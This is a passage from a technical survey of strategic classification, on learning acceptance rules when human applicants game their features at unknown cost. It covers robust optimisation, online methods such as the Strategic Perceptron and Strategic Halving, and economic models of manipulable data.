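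Lechner and Urner also show how to learn a graph that is close to the true one, under certain conditions on the possible rules and graphs. Their method needs a sample of agents for whom the decision-maker can see every available move, which few institutions have. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) finds that when the graph is one of a known list, not knowing which one increases the number of examples needed by a term that grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. But those examples must contain some information about how agents move, and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's decision-maker has none.

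In *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, Xue and Sun (2024) study the wider problem of models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. They bound the harm from a wrong model of that change by the square root of its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The bound works when responses are smooth, as in their credit-scoring simulation, but it can fail on the pass-mark test if the decision-maker overestimates the reach. With a mark of 7 and an assumed reach of 2, the model predicts that nobody will score between 5 and 7. If the reach is really 0.5, agents with natural scores between 5 and 6.5 keep those scores, which makes the divergence infinite. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) instead uses the distance the data would have to move to turn one distribution into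 the other, which stays finite as long as the features have a limited range.

### Choosing a rule for the worst cost in a set

Instead of guessing one cost, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld minimise the worst-case loss over an uncertainty set $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\min_\beta \; \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \; R^c(\beta),$$

where $R^c(\beta)$ is the average loss when agents respond to the rule $\beta$ under the cost $c$. Suppose the decision-maker on the original test knows only that the reach is somewhere between 1 and 3. A mark of 7 produces no errors if the reach is 2, and at most 10% if it is 1 or 3. Every other mark has a worse worst case. A mark of 5 could produce 30%.

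This calculation assumes that all agents have the same reach. If each agent's reach can be anything from 1 to 3, the worst case at a mark of 7 doubles to 20%. This is because unqualified agents just below the border might all have a reach of 3, while qualified agents just above it have a reach of 1. No other mark has a lower worst case. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld remark that agents need not share the same $u_*$ and that knowing an interval for it is enough, but they treat it as fixed for simplicity.

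Finding the best rule is hard when there are many features. An agent's response can jump, since a tiny change in the weights may put acceptance out of reach, and an agent who would have moved a long way then doesn't move at all. Machine-learning researchers often replace the error count with a smoother penalty called the hinge loss, which is zero for decisions that are right by a safe margin and grows steadily otherwise. Levanon and Rosenfeld adapted it to gaming in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022), but their formula fits only straight-line costs. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's version for general costs is

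$$\max\{0,\; 1 - y\,(\beta^\top x + u_*\lVert\beta\rVert_{*,\Sigma})\},$$

where $y$ is 1 for a qualified agent and −1 for an unqualified one, and a score of 0 is enough for acceptance. The inner bracket is the highest score that the agent could reach. If a qualified agent cannot reach 0, or an unqualified one can, the penalty is at least 1. The average penalty is therefore never lower than the error rate, and a rule with a low penalty must also make few errors. Alhanouti and colleagues reuse this loss in their two-stage model, in which today's rule affects tomorrow's costs.

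For qualified agents, the new term can still create dips in the average penalty where a method that always moves downhill gets stuck before it reaches the lowest point. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld add a second, dual-norm penalty, $\lambda u_* \lVert\beta\rVert_{*,\Sigma}$, and prove that it always removes these dips if $\lambda$ is at least the share of qualified agents. The usual alternative penalises large weights without regard to manipulation costs, and it would have to become stronger as the lowest of those costs fell. The dual-norm penalty falls most heavily on weights for the features that cost agents least to manipulate, so it discourages the reliance on nearly costless features that does so much damage in Theorem 3.2.

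In the test, the second penalty can also increase errors. With reaches from 1 to 3 and half of all agents qualified, the smallest sufficient $\lambda$ is one half, and minimising the combined penalty leads to a mark of 8 instead of 7. The dual-norm penalty is largest when the reach is 3, so the method mainly guards against that case. If the reach is 1, a mark of 8 wrongly rejects 20% of agents, twice the worst-case error rate at a mark of 7. The hinge loss guarantees only that the error rate will stay below 48%.

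### The two algorithms

Both algorithms represent the uncertainty set by a lowest and a highest possible value for each feature's entry in the cost matrix. The first uses all the training data in every round. It finds the cost in the set that is worst for the current rule, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that cost. It can find the worst cost without searching the whole set because costs affect the loss only through one number, the dual norm. The loss is piecewise linear in that number, with at most one kink per agent, so the algorithm sorts the kinks and checks the loss at each of them and at the two ends of the range.

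When the dataset is too large to process in every round, a small sample can't reveal which cost is worst for the whole population. The second algorithm therefore keeps a list of candidate costs, gives more weight to those under which the current rule does badly, and adjusts the rule against the weighted mixture. Again, only the dual norm matters, so the list needs only a single sequence of candidates, running from every feature at its high cost to every feature at its low cost. A list of every combination of high and low values would grow exponentially with the number of features.

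Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that after $T$ rounds either algorithm comes within about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the lowest possible worst-case loss, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the gap takes about four times as many rounds. For straight-line distance and several other common distances, this rate doesn't depend on the number of features. This loss is the hinge loss with its added penalty, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the lowest possible worst-case error rate, as the mark of 8 shows.

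The decision-maker needs to know $u_*$, the most that agents would spend, or a range for it, and its uncertainty set must contain the true cost. The guarantees weaken as the set grows, so the decision-maker can't just choose an enormous set to be safe. The true cost may change over time without harm as long as it stays inside the set.

If the true cost is outside the set, there is no guarantee. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjecture that performance would decline gradually as the cost moved further away. Xue and Sun extend their bound to responses outside their set, but that set contains distributions within a certain divergence of a best guess, not costs. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld describe their work as entirely theoretical, and the main text contains no experiments with either algorithm. Others have taken up the general approach of worst-case optimisation, which the survey *Dissecting Performative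 Prediction* (2026) covers alongside methods that first try out several models and estimate the response from the results.

### When the possible costs have no lower limit

Some decision-makers can't specify an uncertainty set because agents may have options the decision-makers have never thought of. Tang, Ho and Liu (2021), in *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior*, consider a teacher who knows that students can study or copy homework, and what each costs them, but not that they can also hire a tutor. The teacher wants the grading rule with the best worst-case result, whatever other actions students might have. Tang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some linear rule is always among the best.

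A guarantee is possible because the known actions limit how badly the unknown ones can turn out. Suppose each exam point is worth 1 to a student, and studying brings 80 points at a cost of 20, for a net gain of 60. The student will choose another action only if its average net gain is at least 60. Since no action has a negative cost, that action must bring at least 60 points on average. A teacher who cares about exam points is therefore guaranteed an average of at least 60, whatever else students can do.

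This result doesn't carry over directly to loans or admissions. Tang and colleagues measure success by the features that agents end up with, so copied homework counts as a success if it raises a score the teacher values. Their rules also give graded rewards instead of a yes or a no. In some cases, the rule with the best worst-case result offers no reward.

### How much the theorems say about "infeasible"

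The population with scores of 4.75 and 5.25 best supports Chang and colleagues' claim. If half the agents are qualified and the reach could be either 0.5 or 2, no pass mark has a worst-case error rate below 50%, because any mark the qualified agents can meet with a reach of 0.5 is one the unqualified agents can meet with a reach of 2. A good rule is therefore infeasible for that population and that uncertainty if the decision-maker has only one attempt.

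Chang and colleagues make a general claim, but Theorem 3.1 establishes only that bad populations exist. A decision-maker with labelled examples of natural features can check whether its own population is bad by counting the agents near the border. On the original test, a mark that ignores gaming has a worst-case error rate of 30%, and knowing only that the reach lies between 1 and 3 is enough to cut that to 10%. The decision-maker can therefore design an incentive without knowing the manipulation cost, and can calculate in advance how far it will fall short of perfection.

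In practice, the harder problem is determining the range of costs. Chang and colleagues observe that Medicare rarely penalises insurers for exaggerating diagnoses, and without penalties to study, an auditor may have to allow for a very wide range. If the reach on the test could be anything from 0 to 5, the best mark would be 7.5. Its worst-case error rate would be 25%, compared with 50% for rejecting everyone.

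## Proofs about a rule that can be revised after watching agents

A decision-maker that can change its rule doesn't need to know the reach in advance, because it can infer the reach from agents' responses. Suppose the reach on the test could be anything from 0 to 5, and the decision-maker starts with a pass mark of 7.5, the best single choice. If the reach is really 2, everyone with a natural score between 5.5 and 7.5 submits exactly 7.5, which leaves a gap in the submitted scores from 5.5 up to the mark. The width of the gap is the reach, so the decision-maker can move the mark to 7 and make no more errors. Its only errors are in the first round, when it wrongly rejects the 5% of agents with natural scores between 5 and 5.5.

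Revision also helps with the population for which no single rule worked, in which half the agents have a natural score of 4.75, half have 5.25, and the reach is either 0.5 or 2. With a mark of 6.5, everybody passes if the reach is 2 and nobody passes if it is 0.5. Half of those decisions are wrong, but the result reveals the true reach. The mark can then be changed to 5.5 for a reach of 0.5, or to 7 for a reach of 2, which separates the two groups perfectly.

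Both examples are easy because a whole cohort responds to the same mark and every agent has the same reach. Researchers have proved results for harder cases, in which agents arrive one at a time, rules use many features, or each agent has its own cost.

### Regret when agents would have responded differently

Learning theorists usually judge a method by its regret: its total loss minus the loss of the best fixed rule, chosen with hindsight. Gaming complicates the comparison, because agents would have submitted different data under a different rule. Stackelberg regret takes this into account. If $x'_t(f)$ is what agent $t$ would submit under the rule $f$, $y_t$ is the truth about that agent and $\ell$ is the loss, the Stackelberg regret after $T$ agents is

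$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(f_t(x'_t(f_t)),\, y_t\big) \;-\; \min_{f} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(f(x'_t(f)),\, y_t\big).$$

Ordinary regret would use the data that agents actually submitted, $x'_t(f_t)$, in both sums. If the mark is 6 on the test with a reach of 2, agents with natural scores between 4 and 6 all submit 6. Accepting them admits the unqualified agents between 4 and 5, while a slightly higher cut-off would reject the qualified ones between 5 and 6. Either way, 10% of decisions are wrong, and no other cut-off does better on the submitted scores. The ordinary regret is therefore zero, although a mark of 7 would have produced no errors once agents had responded to it. The Stackelberg regret accounts for that response, so it grows by one wrong decision for every ten agents.

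Podimata cites a proof by Chen, Liu and Podimata that low ordinary regret and low Stackelberg regret can be incompatible. In some settings, if a method keeps either one low, the other grows in proportion to the number of agents.

If Stackelberg regret grows more slowly than the number of agents, the average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule, but that rule may still be poor. For example, when half the agents have a reach of 1 and half a reach of 3, 10% of decisions are wrong even with the best pass mark.

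### Learning from small random changes to the rule

Dong and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind for unknown costs. Their decision-maker uses linear rules and learns only from the features each agent submits and, afterwards, whether that agent was qualified. In their model, only unqualified agents game. They explain this assumption with the example of spam, where a filter might reach its best accuracy only if legitimate senders also disguised their messages, and few people would want such a filter.

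Dong and colleagues give each agent its own features, true label and cost function $d_t$, and they state that the cost can differ between agents. Their most detailed theorem has a separate cost matrix for every agent. Agents share only the general form of their utility. Hu and colleagues are therefore right that the agents have individual costs, and Podimata's survey is wrong about costs when it describes the agents as homogeneous.

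In this model, agents want the highest score they can get, net of cost, and not just acceptance. If a rule gives a single feature the weight $\beta$ and moving it by $m$ costs $\tfrac{k}{2}m^2$, an unqualified agent moves by $\beta/k$ and raises its score by $\beta^2/k$. The decision-maker doesn't know $k$, but the gain is a convex function of the weight for any $k$. The usual smooth penalties for accepting an unqualified agent are then convex too, so a descent method will not get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

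Dong and colleagues prove this for any cost that depends only on the change in features and satisfies three conditions:

- every change has a positive cost;
- the cost function is convex;
- multiplying a change by $a$ multiplies its cost by $a^r$, for some $r$ greater than 1.

Squared distance meets the condition, but plain distance does not. With plain distance, each extra unit of movement adds the same amount to the score and has the same cost, so an agent either stays where it is or wants to move without limit. The restriction to unqualified gamers also matters, because a higher score lowers the penalty for a qualified agent, and the gain from gaming could make the penalty concave instead of convex.

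The decision-maker can't calculate how to change the weights to reduce its loss on an agent with hidden costs, so it experiments. It publishes a rule that differs slightly and at random from its current one, observes the loss, and moves the current weights in the opposite direction from the random change, by an amount proportional to the loss. Any single step may be badly wrong, but on average the steps point in a direction that reduces the loss. For qualified agents, whose features are natural, the decision-maker can calculate that direction exactly.

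With $d$ features and $n$ agents, if a constant share of the agents game the rule, the expected Stackelberg regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{d}\,n^{3/4}$. The bound on the average excess loss therefore falls like $\sqrt{d}/n^{1/4}$, and halving it takes 16 times as many agents. Leaving out constants, a rule with ten features needs about 16 million agents to bring this bound down to 0.05. Dong and colleagues mention another method whose regret grows like $d^{9.5}\sqrt{n}$. This grows more slowly with the number of agents, but with ten features it would become the smaller of the two only after about $10^{36}$ agents.

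The decision-maker still needs to know a floor below which no agent's cost of gaming falls. To choose the size of its experiments, it needs limits on how large the loss can be and how fast it can change, and these depend on how little gaming can cost in the easiest direction. Knowing this floor requires much less information than knowing the cost function.

### A cut-off that adapts to an unknown reach

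Agents who care only about acceptance are harder to learn from, because a tiny change in the rule can make an agent give up altogether. *The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) adapts the Perceptron, a classic method for learning linear rules, to this case. The classic Perceptron changes its weights only after a mistake, adding the features of a wrongly rejected agent or subtracting those of a wrongly accepted one. If some linear rule classifies every agent correctly and every agent is at least a margin $\gamma$ from its border, the classic Perceptron makes at most $(R/\gamma)^2$ mistakes, where $R$ is the greatest distance of any agent from the origin.

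When agents game the rule, the Perceptron may never stop making mistakes. In an example from the paper, the weights start at $(1,0)$, the cut-off is 0 and everyone has a reach of 0.5. A qualified agent at $(0,-1)$ and an unqualified one at $(-0.5,-1)$ take turns to arrive. The unqualified agent moves to $(0,-1)$, where the qualified one stands, and is accepted. The Perceptron subtracts those features from the weights, giving $(1,1)$. The qualified agent is then about 0.71 from the border, too far to move, and the rule wrongly rejects it. The Perceptron adds its features, the weights return to $(1,0)$, and the cycle repeats forever, although weights of $(1,0.5)$ would classify both agents correctly.

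Ahmadi and colleagues raise the cut-off by the reach $\alpha$ and correct the data the method learns from. Agents who game the rule move only far enough to pass, so only those exactly on the cut-off can have moved. When an agent there turns out to be unqualified, the method moves the agent's features back by the full reach before subtracting them from the weights. This may move them too far, but that only makes the agent look less qualified, so the update still improves the weights. The method makes at most $((R+\alpha)/\gamma)^2$ mistakes, however many agents arrive.

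If the decision-maker doesn't know the reach, it starts with a guess. If an agent falls short of the cut-off by less than the guessed reach, the guess is too high, because an agent with that reach would have moved up to the cut-off. This is the gap from the opening example, checked for one agent at a time. If the method makes more mistakes than a nearly correct guess would allow, the guess is too low. The decision-maker can use these two signs to narrow down the reach by binary search over values half a margin apart. If it doesn't know the margin either, it can start with a large guess for the margin and halve it whenever mistakes exceed the limit.

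The number of mistakes then grows like $(R/\gamma)^2\log(R/\gamma)$. Suppose $R$ is ten times the margin and the reach could be as large as $R$. The guarantee is at most 100 mistakes without gaming, 400 with a known reach, and about 8,400 with an unknown one. These are upper bounds for the worst possible sequence of agents, not forecasts. A lender with a million applicants could tolerate 8,400 mistakes, but the bound is no use to a lender with only 5,000 applicants.

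The unknown-cost version assumes that all agents have the same reach and that the cost of a change depends on straight-line distance. When each feature has its own unknown cost, Ahmadi and colleagues can extend it only to the case where agents can change a single feature, because otherwise the decision-maker can't tell which feature an agent has changed. They also allow reach to differ between agents, but by no more than half the margin, and the decision-maker must know the range of reaches. If agents had reaches of 1 and 3, for example, nobody could have a natural score within 4 points of the border.

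*Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) extends the method for known costs to other ways of measuring distance. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (December 2025) allows for noise but still assumes the same cost per unit of distance for everyone.

### Hidden reaches that differ between agents

Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023), in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, drop the assumption that all agents have the same reach. Each agent's reach can be any non-negative number, and the decision-maker never observes it. The decision-maker does know how to measure distance between features and has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which would make no mistakes once agents had responded to it.

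What the decision-maker can achieve depends on whether and when it sees the natural features. A teacher may know how well each student writes before assigning a take-home essay, which the student might complete with outside help. A college that asks applicants for all their SAT scores learns about earlier attempts, but only after publishing its criteria. Many decision-makers see only the submitted features, and some see neither version.

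| What the decision-maker sees | Most mistakes with 1,024 candidate rules | Growth in agents needed when they come from a stable population |
|---|---|---|
| Natural features before it chooses the rule, submitted features afterwards | 10 | About the logarithm of the number of rules |
| Both, but only afterwards | 1,023 | At most about the square of the logarithm |
| Submitted features only, afterwards | 1,023 | Unsettled |
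| Neither | 1,023 | In proportion to the number of rules |

The result of 10 comes from a method called Strategic Halving. For any one agent, the method describes each candidate rule by a single number, the distance from the agent's natural features to the nearest features that the rule accepts. The rule accepts the agent if this distance is no greater than the agent's reach.

1. Keep a list of all candidate rules that no agent has yet contradicted.
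2. When an agent arrives, calculate its distance to each rule on the list and publish the rule at the median distance.
3. If the rule rejects a qualified agent, delete that rule and all those at least as far away. The agent could not reach any of them, but it could have reached the right one.
4. If the rule accepts an unqualified agent, delete that rule and all those at least as near. The agent could have reached every one of them, but not the right one.

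For example, suppose the rules are pass marks, the median mark on the list is 7.5, and a qualified agent has a natural score of 5.5. If the agent fails, its reach must be less than 2, so the decision-maker can delete every mark from 7.5 upwards. Each mistake removes at least half the list, so ten mistakes reduce 1,024 rules to one. The decision-maker finds the right rule without working out anyone's exact reach.

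Strategic Halving may publish a different rule for each agent, which suits take-home essays better than bank loans. A decision-maker that must publish before it sees the agent can't find the median, and Shao and colleagues show with a star-shaped example how much this matters. The star has a centre and 1,024 points around it. Moving from the centre to a point takes a reach of 1, and moving between points takes a reach of 2. Each candidate rule accepts one point and nothing else. Whatever rule the decision-maker publishes, an adversary can choose an agent that it will get wrong:

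- If the rule rejects everything, the adversary sends a qualified agent from the centre with a reach of 1. Every candidate rule would have accepted this agent, so the mistake eliminates none of them.
- If the rule accepts the centre, an unqualified agent arrives there with a reach of 0. Every candidate would have rejected it, and again the decision-maker learns nothing.
- If the rule accepts one of the points, an unqualified agent arrives at that point with a reach of 0. This eliminates only the candidate that accepts the point.

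The decision-maker can therefore make 1,023 mistakes before only one candidate remains. It could do as well by trying the candidates in any order and dropping each one after its first mistake.

The adversary in this example is unusually powerful. Two agents can have identical features at the centre, yet only the one with the longer reach is qualified. Shao and colleagues' model permits this because it defines who is qualified by what the perfect rule would decide after gaming. That definition may suit cases where reach reflects talent or persistence, but it is less natural where reach reflects money, as with families who can afford more SAT preparation.

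Choosing rules at random helps for a while. If the decision-maker publishes a random rule from its remaining list, the adversary can no longer be sure of causing a mistake. With 1,024 candidates, the expected number of mistakes among the first 1,000 agents is at most about 167, whereas a method without randomness can get all 1,000 wrong. But this limit rises with the square root of the number of agents and returns to 1,023 after about 38,000 agents. Shao and colleagues prove that, for some sets of rules, an adversary can force a total of 1,023 mistakes even on a method that uses randomness.

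### When agents come from a stable population

Few institutions face an adversary who picks each applicant. If agents come at random from a stable population, and the decision-maker sees their natural features after publishing a rule, Shao and colleagues have a much better randomised method. It repeatedly combines a random number of candidate rules and publishes the result, which accepts an agent if any of those candidates would. After each mistake, it deletes candidates by distance, as Strategic Halving does. Its final rule accepts an agent if either of two surviving candidates would.

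The number of agents this method needs grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. Any method that must end with a single rule from the original list can need a number of agents proportional to the length of the list. However, the proven bound for the first method includes a constant of 320, so by that bound it needs fewer agents than trying the rules one by one only when there are at least a few thousand candidates. With a million candidates, it needs less than a hundredth as many.

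These results all assume that each agent can reach any features within some distance of its natural ones. Suppose instead that one applicant can hire an essay coach but can't change schools, and another can change schools but can't afford a coach. Their options no longer form circles of different sizes around their natural features, so the rules have no common order from near to far. The decision-maker then learns nothing about other rules from one agent's failure under one rule. Shao and colleagues prove that, for some sets of options, both the number of mistakes and the number of agents needed grow almost in proportion to the number of candidate rules. This holds even if the decision-maker sees the natural features first, because all agents in their construction have the same ones.

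*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* avoids this problem by assuming a known list of possible manipulation graphs. If no agent has more than $k$ possible moves and the decision-maker sees agents' natural features before publishing its rule, the number of mistakes is at most of the order of $dk\log k + \log|\mathcal{G}|$. Here $d$ (the Littlestone dimension) is the number of mistakes the best method would make without gaming, and $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of graphs on the list. If the decision-maker sees those features only after publishing its rule, any method without randomness can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to $|\mathcal{G}|$. The timing therefore matters for graphs, as it does for distances.

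For a stable population, the paper gives a method for discovering the true graph by experiment. When an agent arrives, the decision-maker publishes a rule that rejects the agent's natural features and accepts everything else. The agent then makes one of its possible moves at random, which reveals that move. This would be expensive for a bank, which would have to lend to every applicant who could change anything during the experiment. The paper's conclusion that gaming never makes a learnable set of rules unlearnable also requires a limit on the number of possible moves. Filmus and colleagues' counterexample has no such limit, because its agents can move to any point within a certain distance.

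### Learning from data without labels

A university that publishes new admission criteria each year won't know for several years whether the students it admits will graduate. *Strategic Classification with Unknown User Manipulations* (Lechner, Urner and Ben-David, 2023) uses this example to motivate a different method. The decision-maker starts with one sample of natural features from people whose outcomes it knows, then sees only what applicants submit under each new rule.

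This can be enough to measure the reach. On the test, the decision-maker knows from the original sample that a quarter of agents have natural scores of at least 7.5. If 45% submit passing scores after the decision-maker sets the mark at 7.5, a fifth of all agents must have moved up to it, so the reach is 2. The decision-maker doesn't need to know who moved or whether they were qualified. Agents also don't have to choose their lowest-cost move, as long as everyone who can get accepted does so.

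Lechner and colleagues prove that this works when the possible manipulation graphs are nested, meaning each one allows every move the previous one does and possibly more. The simplest case is when all agents share the same unknown reach. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required, and a constant number is enough if some rule has zero loss. The method might therefore be practical even for a university with one round a year.

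However, they use Lechner and Urner's stricter loss, which also counts every rejected agent who could move far enough to be accepted. On the test with a reach of 2, this loss is 20% at every mark from 5 to 7. Minimising it therefore does not favour 7, where all decisions are correct, over 5, where a fifth are wrong. The loss suits a decision-maker that wants to prevent gaming and the burden it places on qualified people, but not one that cares only about correct decisions.

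### Which decision-makers can use these methods

Dong and colleagues' theorem contradicts the general claim, made seven years later by Chang and colleagues, that incentive design is infeasible when costs are unknown. The theorem does not settle whether a given institution can use such results.

Most of the methods revise the rule after every agent or every mistake. A university that applies one set of criteria to 10,000 applicants could make thousands of wrong decisions before its first revision, so a limit of 10 mistakes, or even 1,023, is of little use to it. Lechner and colleagues' method suits large cohorts better because a large cohort reveals more about agents' reach at once.

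The decision-maker also has to find out who was qualified. Strategic Halving and the Strategic Perceptron both learn from wrongly rejected agents, but a bank doesn't see whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. Podimata describes a method by Harris and colleagues (2023) for decision-makers who learn the outcome only when they accept an agent. The method keeps regret low and gives agents no reason to game, but it assumes all agents have the same reach.

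Strategic Halving and the basic Strategic Perceptron also require a perfect rule. If half the agents have a reach of 1 and half a reach of 3, no pass mark is perfect, and Strategic Halving could delete the best available mark after one unlucky applicant. Regret guarantees don't require a perfect rule. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) proves that, for agents who move along a manipulation graph, regret can be kept from growing faster than $\sqrt{T\log|\mathcal{H}|}$, where $T$ is the number of agents and $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidate rules. This is the best possible rate even without gaming. With 1,024 candidates and 10,000 agents, it means about 260 more mistakes than the best candidate would make, leaving out constants.

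Agents also have to know the current rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* considers agents who work out their best move from past rules. If they sometimes choose the move that looks second best, the decision-maker can keep making mistakes forever, even though a perfect rule exists. These methods require frequent rule changes, so the decision-maker has to make sure that agents notice each one.

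Finally, agents might hold back to mislead the decision-maker. Suppose everyone taking the test with a reach of 2 behaves in the first year as if the reach were only 0.5. The decision-maker lowers the mark from 7.5 to 5.5, and the next year everyone with a natural score of at least 3.5 can pass. People who apply for one loan have no reason to hold back, because they would lose the loan and only later applicants would benefit. A large health insurer that deals with Medicare every year could itself benefit in later years.

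Haghtalab and colleagues studied such patient agents in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022). They propose that the decision-maker react slowly to what it observes. If agents value future gains less than present ones, a long enough delay makes holding back unprofitable, but it also leaves a bad rule in place for longer.

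## Economic theory of rules for agents with private costs

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for agents who know things about themselves that the decision-maker does not. Auctions and taxes are standard examples. Economists in this field usually assume that the decision-maker can't see any individual agent's cost but knows how costs are distributed in the population. Dong and colleagues' decision-maker knows less than this, while most papers on strategic classification assume more knowledge. Economists then look for the best rule the decision-maker can set with what it knows, and work out how much worse the decision-maker does than if it could see every cost.

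The test with reaches of 1 and 3 points showed that knowing the distribution doesn't guarantee a perfect pass mark. Suppose half the agents can add 2 points by gaming and the other half only 0.5. Every mark from 5.5 to 7 gives the wrong result for 7.5% of all agents. A mark of 5.5 wrongly accepts 15% of the first group, a mark of 7 wrongly rejects 15% of the second, and marks in between produce some of each error. Marks outside this range do worse. The errors come from the difference in how many points the two groups can add, not from the amount of gaming. If the groups could add 5 and 3.5 points, the best marks would run from 8.5 to 10 and would still give the wrong result for 7.5% of agents. If everyone could add 5 points, a mark of 10 would produce no errors.

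Knowing the distribution is more useful when the groups are unequal. If 90% of agents can add 2 points, a decision-maker who sets the mark at 7 misjudges only 1.5% of all agents. One who believed that only 10% could add 2 points would set it at 5.5 and misjudge 13.5%.

### How differences in gaming ability muddle the data

A submitted score of 7 may come from a natural 5 and a lot of gaming, or from a natural 6.5 and a little. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses the general problem, in which agents differ in both natural features and gaming ability, and a single observed number can't reveal both. The paper shows that when agents have more to gain from a high number, or can manipulate it more easily, the number reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural features. Showing the data to additional observers can therefore harm those who already use it. If landlords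 start to check credit scores, for example, people have more reason to game their scores, and lenders may learn less from the scores.

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik ask what a decision-maker should do about it. The decision is now a number, such as a credit limit or a search ranking, and it should match the agent's natural feature $\eta$ as closely as possible. The decision-maker multiplies the observed feature by a weight $w$ and adds a constant. An agent with gaming ability $\gamma$ pays $d^2/(2\gamma)$ to move its feature by $d$ and gains $wd$ from the better decision, so it chooses $d = w\gamma$. The decision-maker observes

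$$x = \eta + w\gamma.$$

Suppose $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are independent, each has a variance of 1, and the decision-maker knows both averages. It can then set the constant so that decisions are right on average. The expected squared error that remains is

$$(w-1)^2 + w^4.$$

The first term arises because a weight below 1 understates natural differences. The second comes from differences in gaming ability, which enter the decision multiplied by $w^2$ because the weight determines how much agents game and then multiplies the result.

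| Weight | How the decision-maker arrives at it | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the data | 1 |
| 1 | Assumes that nobody games | 1 |
| 0.68 | Uses the best weight for the data that this same weight produces | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Commits in advance to the weight with the lowest error | 0.29 |

A decision-maker who takes the data at face value does no better here than one who ignores them. If everyone had the same gaming ability, the second term would disappear, and the decision-maker could avoid all errors by using a weight of 1 and subtracting the same amount from everyone. Similarly, it can raise a pass mark to offset gaming when everyone can inflate their score by the same amount. The uniform cut to Medicare Advantage risk scores is roughly this kind of correction, so it leaves the differences between plans in place.

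### Committing to use less of the data

Many institutions respond to gaming by refitting their rule to recent data. In the example, a decision-maker who starts with a weight of 1 gets a weight of 0.5 after refitting. Agents then game less, the data improve, and the next estimate is 0.8. Further refits give 0.61 and 0.73, and the weights gradually settle at 0.68, where refitting changes nothing. Frankel and Kartik call this a fixed point. The weight of 0.61 had an error of 0.29, lower than the 0.32 at the fixed point, but the decision-maker abandoned it because the resulting data seemed to justify a higher weight.

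Frankel and Kartik prove that, in their linear model, the best committed weight is lower than any positive fixed point. At the fixed point, the decision-maker already uses its data as well as it can, so lowering the weight slightly does little harm, and the resulting drop in gaming makes the data noticeably better. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.65 reduces the error from poor data by about 0.021 and adds 0.004 of error from not making full use of the data.

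The decision-maker has to keep the weight at 0.59 even after agents have responded to it, when a weight of 0.74 would be best for their data and would reduce the error from 0.29 to 0.26. If agents expect the decision-maker to switch, they game more from the start. A search engine with a dominant position may be able to commit to the lower weight, but a bank in a competitive market probably can't, because its rivals would use the information it ignored. Frankel and Kartik suggest that competition between lenders or colleges may therefore make their decisions less accurate, and that there may be a case for government intervention.

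Moving from 0.68 to 0.59 also reduces what agents spend on gaming by a quarter. Milli and colleagues found that accuracy and the burden on qualified people rise together, but their rule gives a yes or a no, and raising the cut-off makes it more accurate. Here the decision-maker improves accuracy by weakening the incentive to game.

Commitment improves accuracy only slightly in this example, but it can matter much more when the agents with the lowest natural features game the most. Frankel and Kartik give the example of online sellers who cut corners on their products and also buy fake reviews. In an extreme case, refitting leads to a weight near 4, at which gaming almost cancels the natural differences between agents and makes the data nearly worthless. The best committed weight is near 2. Gaming then halves every natural difference, but the weight doubles it back to its original size, so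 the decisions are almost perfect.

A yes-or-no rule can weaken the incentive to game in a similar way if the decision-maker chooses the pass mark at random after agents have submitted their scores. Frankel and Kartik cite an argument for random decisions by Braverman and Garg (2019), and Zuo and Khalili use a random mark for fairness. Suppose the mark on the test can fall anywhere between 3.9 and 6.1. An extra point raises an agent's chance of passing by about 45 percentage points, so it is worth about 0.45. The cost of adding that point is at least 0.5, even for agents who can add 2 points to get a certain pass, so nobody games. The rule misjudges 5.5% of agents, compared with 7.5% for the best fixed mark.

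Agents with the same natural score also have the same chance of passing, whatever their gaming ability. But an agent with a natural score of 5.5 fails 27% of the time through bad luck, which a university might find hard to defend. The range also has to widen as gaming gets easier. If the two groups could add 4 and 3.5 points, the best fixed mark would misjudge 2.5% of agents, while a random mark spread widely enough to stop gaming would misjudge about 11%.

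### When gaming ability is useful information

These calculations treat gaming ability as noise, but an admissions office may value the persistence that test preparation takes. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) tested this in *Stakes and Signals* with the ENEM, a Brazilian exam that the government used to assess high schools. Federal universities adopted it for admissions between 2009 and 2017, at different times in different states, so similar students took the same exam with very different stakes.

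When the stakes rose, the gap in average scores between private-school and public-school students widened by about 10%, which is consistent with richer students preparing more. But the correlation between scores and staying in college or graduating also rose, by roughly 10–30%. It rose even among students on the same college programmes, so high scorers attending programmes with higher graduation rates doesn't fully explain the increase. Reyes and colleagues found that private-school students had improved across a wide range of skills, especially those that predict success in college. Their results for earnings were inconclusive because they observed graduates too early in their careers.

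Frankel and Kartik allow for this possibility. Suppose the decision should match a weighted average of the natural feature and gaming ability. In the example above, if gaming ability's weight is more than about 0.38, the decision-maker should rely on the data more than refitting suggests, not less. A decision-maker therefore needs to know what gaming ability predicts as well as how much it varies.

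### Scores built from several features

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) studies an intermediary, such as the American credit-scoring company FICO, that commits to a formula for combining many features into a score. A separate lender sees only the score and makes whatever decision looks best given it. Each agent's ability to game each feature is private, but everyone knows the distribution of these abilities.

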